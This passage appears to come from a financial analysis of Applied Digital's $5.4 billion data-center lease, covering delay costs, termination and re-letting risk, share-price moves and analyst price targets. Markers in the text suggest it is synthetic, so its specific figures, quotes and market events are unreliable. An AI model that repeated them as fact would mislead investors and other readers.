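If the term runs from delivery, the tenant would still pay the announced $5.4 billion after a six-month delay. Applied Digital would go without about $115 million in the summer of 2028 and collect the last six months of rent in 2046. The lease would be worth almost 5% less because the rent would arrive later.

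With a fixed end date, the owner also loses rent from the last six months of the base term, when rent is highest. This lowers the present value by only about another $30 million because that rent is so far in the future.

Meanwhile, Applied Digital would owe interest on the money it had already borrowed, with no rent from the building to cover it. Six months of interest on $1.56 billion comes to $55 million at 7% or $72 million at 9.25%, and Macquarie's preferred claim would grow by about $22 million. Adding these costs to the fall in present value would double-count them, since the discount rate already allows for the cost of money.

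A delay costs less if it comes early in the project. If a permit takes six months longer than planned and Applied Digital has spent little, it can postpone its borrowing by six months too. A late transformer in an otherwise finished building would delay the rent after nearly all of the $1.95 billion had been spent.

Some leases also compensate tenants for late delivery. Applied Digital has not disclosed such a term, but if this lease gives a day of free rent for each day of delay, a six-month delay would cost the owner about another $115 million.

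A delay at an earlier campus would reduce the company's income sooner. A six-month delay in opening Delta Forge 1 could push back up to $210 million of rent, or 13% of the minimum payments due in the year to May 2028.

### Termination and finding another tenant

Applied Digital could lose the lease if construction is delayed long enough. The company warns in its annual report that, in certain circumstances, tenants "may have the right to terminate applicable leases" if construction runs significantly late. The individual leases presumably define what counts as significant.

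Whether the tenant would use that right depends partly on the rental market. If rents keep rising, it would have little reason to give up a building leased at 2026 prices, even a late one, especially if it has already ordered chips for it. The tenant is more likely to leave or demand a lower rent if rents have fallen, which is also when the owner would have the most trouble replacing it.

Applied Digital also warns that it may be unable to re-let a building "in a timely or profitable manner." Under the earlier cost and debt assumptions, income would still cover interest at 7% if a new tenant paid up to 43% less than the November tenant's starting rent. If interest were 9.25%, the new tenant could pay up to 28% less. These figures exclude principal repayments, payments to Macquarie and the cost of carrying an empty building, which would be $109 million a year in interest at 7%.

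Any termination fee might go to lenders. Prior reported that the 7% notes for Polaris Forge 1 require Applied Digital to use certain termination fees to repay the notes unless it finds a replacement tenant. Notes for the building leased in November may have a similar provision. A tenant that left because the building was late would presumably owe no fee.

Applied Digital's main reply is that demand for data centers like its own is strong. In July it called that demand "extremely robust," and the rent on the November lease supports this. A replacement tenant today might well pay more than CoreWeave or the earlier hyperscalers do. But a tenant would be most tempted to leave in a weak market, and today's rents are not a reliable indication of what a new tenant would pay then.

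Investors should learn of a termination quickly, because US rules generally require listed companies to report the end of a material agreement within four business days. A renegotiation could be harder to spot, because it might first appear as an unexplained fall in minimum payments.

### The share price

Applied Digital's shares had fallen sharply before the announcement. They reached a 52-week high of $49.65 on 28 May and closed at $23.81 on 7 October, according to *Applied Digital Corporation Q1 FY2027 Earnings* (Pawar, 2026). By 20 November they had lost more than half of that.

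| Date | Closing price | Change on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 20 November | $11.49 | Down 18% |
| Monday 23 November, lease announced | $13.82 | Up 20% |
| Tuesday 24 November | $12.22 | Down 12% |

The shares fell 18% to $11.49 on Friday, which implies a price of about $14 on Thursday, and Monday's rise did not quite make up for the fall. They were up by as much as 31% during Monday's trading but lost a third of that gain by the close. By Tuesday evening they were only 6% above Friday's price.

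Investors cannot credit all of Monday's rise in Applied Digital's shares to the lease, because AI shares rallied that day. *Applied Digital vermietet Rechenzentrum für 5,4 Mrd. Dollar* (Seyfferth, 2026), published on the German site Dr. Web, also reported that shares in the chipmaker Nvidia were up more than 25% before the market opened, after the company brought back Jensen Huang. That news would probably have lifted Applied Digital's shares even without the lease.

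The size of the gain also suggests that other news contributed. Based on the 297.1 million shares outstanding at the end of August, the company's market value rose by about $0.69 billion on Monday. On the earlier estimates of rent and building cost, the base term is worth $0.1 billion more than the cost of the building at a 10% discount rate, or $0.46 billion more at 7.9%. Both figures are values at the building's opening in 2028, before Macquarie's share. Investors may have also taken the higher rent as a sign of what Applied Digital could charge for its next leases, though, and valued the company accordingly.

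### The analysts

Two brokerages cut their price targets after the announcement but remained favorable. Lucid Capital lowered its target from $83 to $40 the same day and kept its Buy rating. Roth Capital lowered its target from $35 to $28 the next day and said the higher rent per megawatt supported its long-held view of where the company's rents were heading.

Lucid may have cut its price target mostly because the shares had fallen, not because it disliked the lease. The cut was 52%, the same percentage that the shares had lost between 7 October and 20 November. Even after the cuts, both targets were more than twice Tuesday's price.

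Lucid's $40 target would value the company at about six times the revenue analysts expect in the year to May 2028, according to Scott. Based on the August share count, that implies revenue of about $2 billion. Tenants are due to pay $1.58 billion of minimum rent that year, so the forecast depends heavily on buildings opening on time. The November lease adds little to the forecast because its building should open at the very end of that year or just after.

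Scott considers the interest rate on Applied Digital's next project debt the most important factor. At 9.25% rather than 7%, the company would pay about $230 million more in interest each year on $10.2 billion. Analysts already expect it to lose money through fiscal 2029.

The low share price is a problem if Applied Digital has to sell stock, because it would need to issue more shares to raise the same amount, leaving each existing share with a smaller claim on the rent. It already had 32% more shares outstanding in August 2026 than in May 2025. If Macquarie funds the three newest campuses and the November building on the terms described earlier, Applied Digital's own contribution would be about $720 million. Raising all of it by selling stock at October's price of $23.81 would increase the number of shares by about 10%, compared with 20% at $12.22. Applied Digital can sell less stock by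 using its cash and credit line, or money it recovers by refinancing finished campuses.
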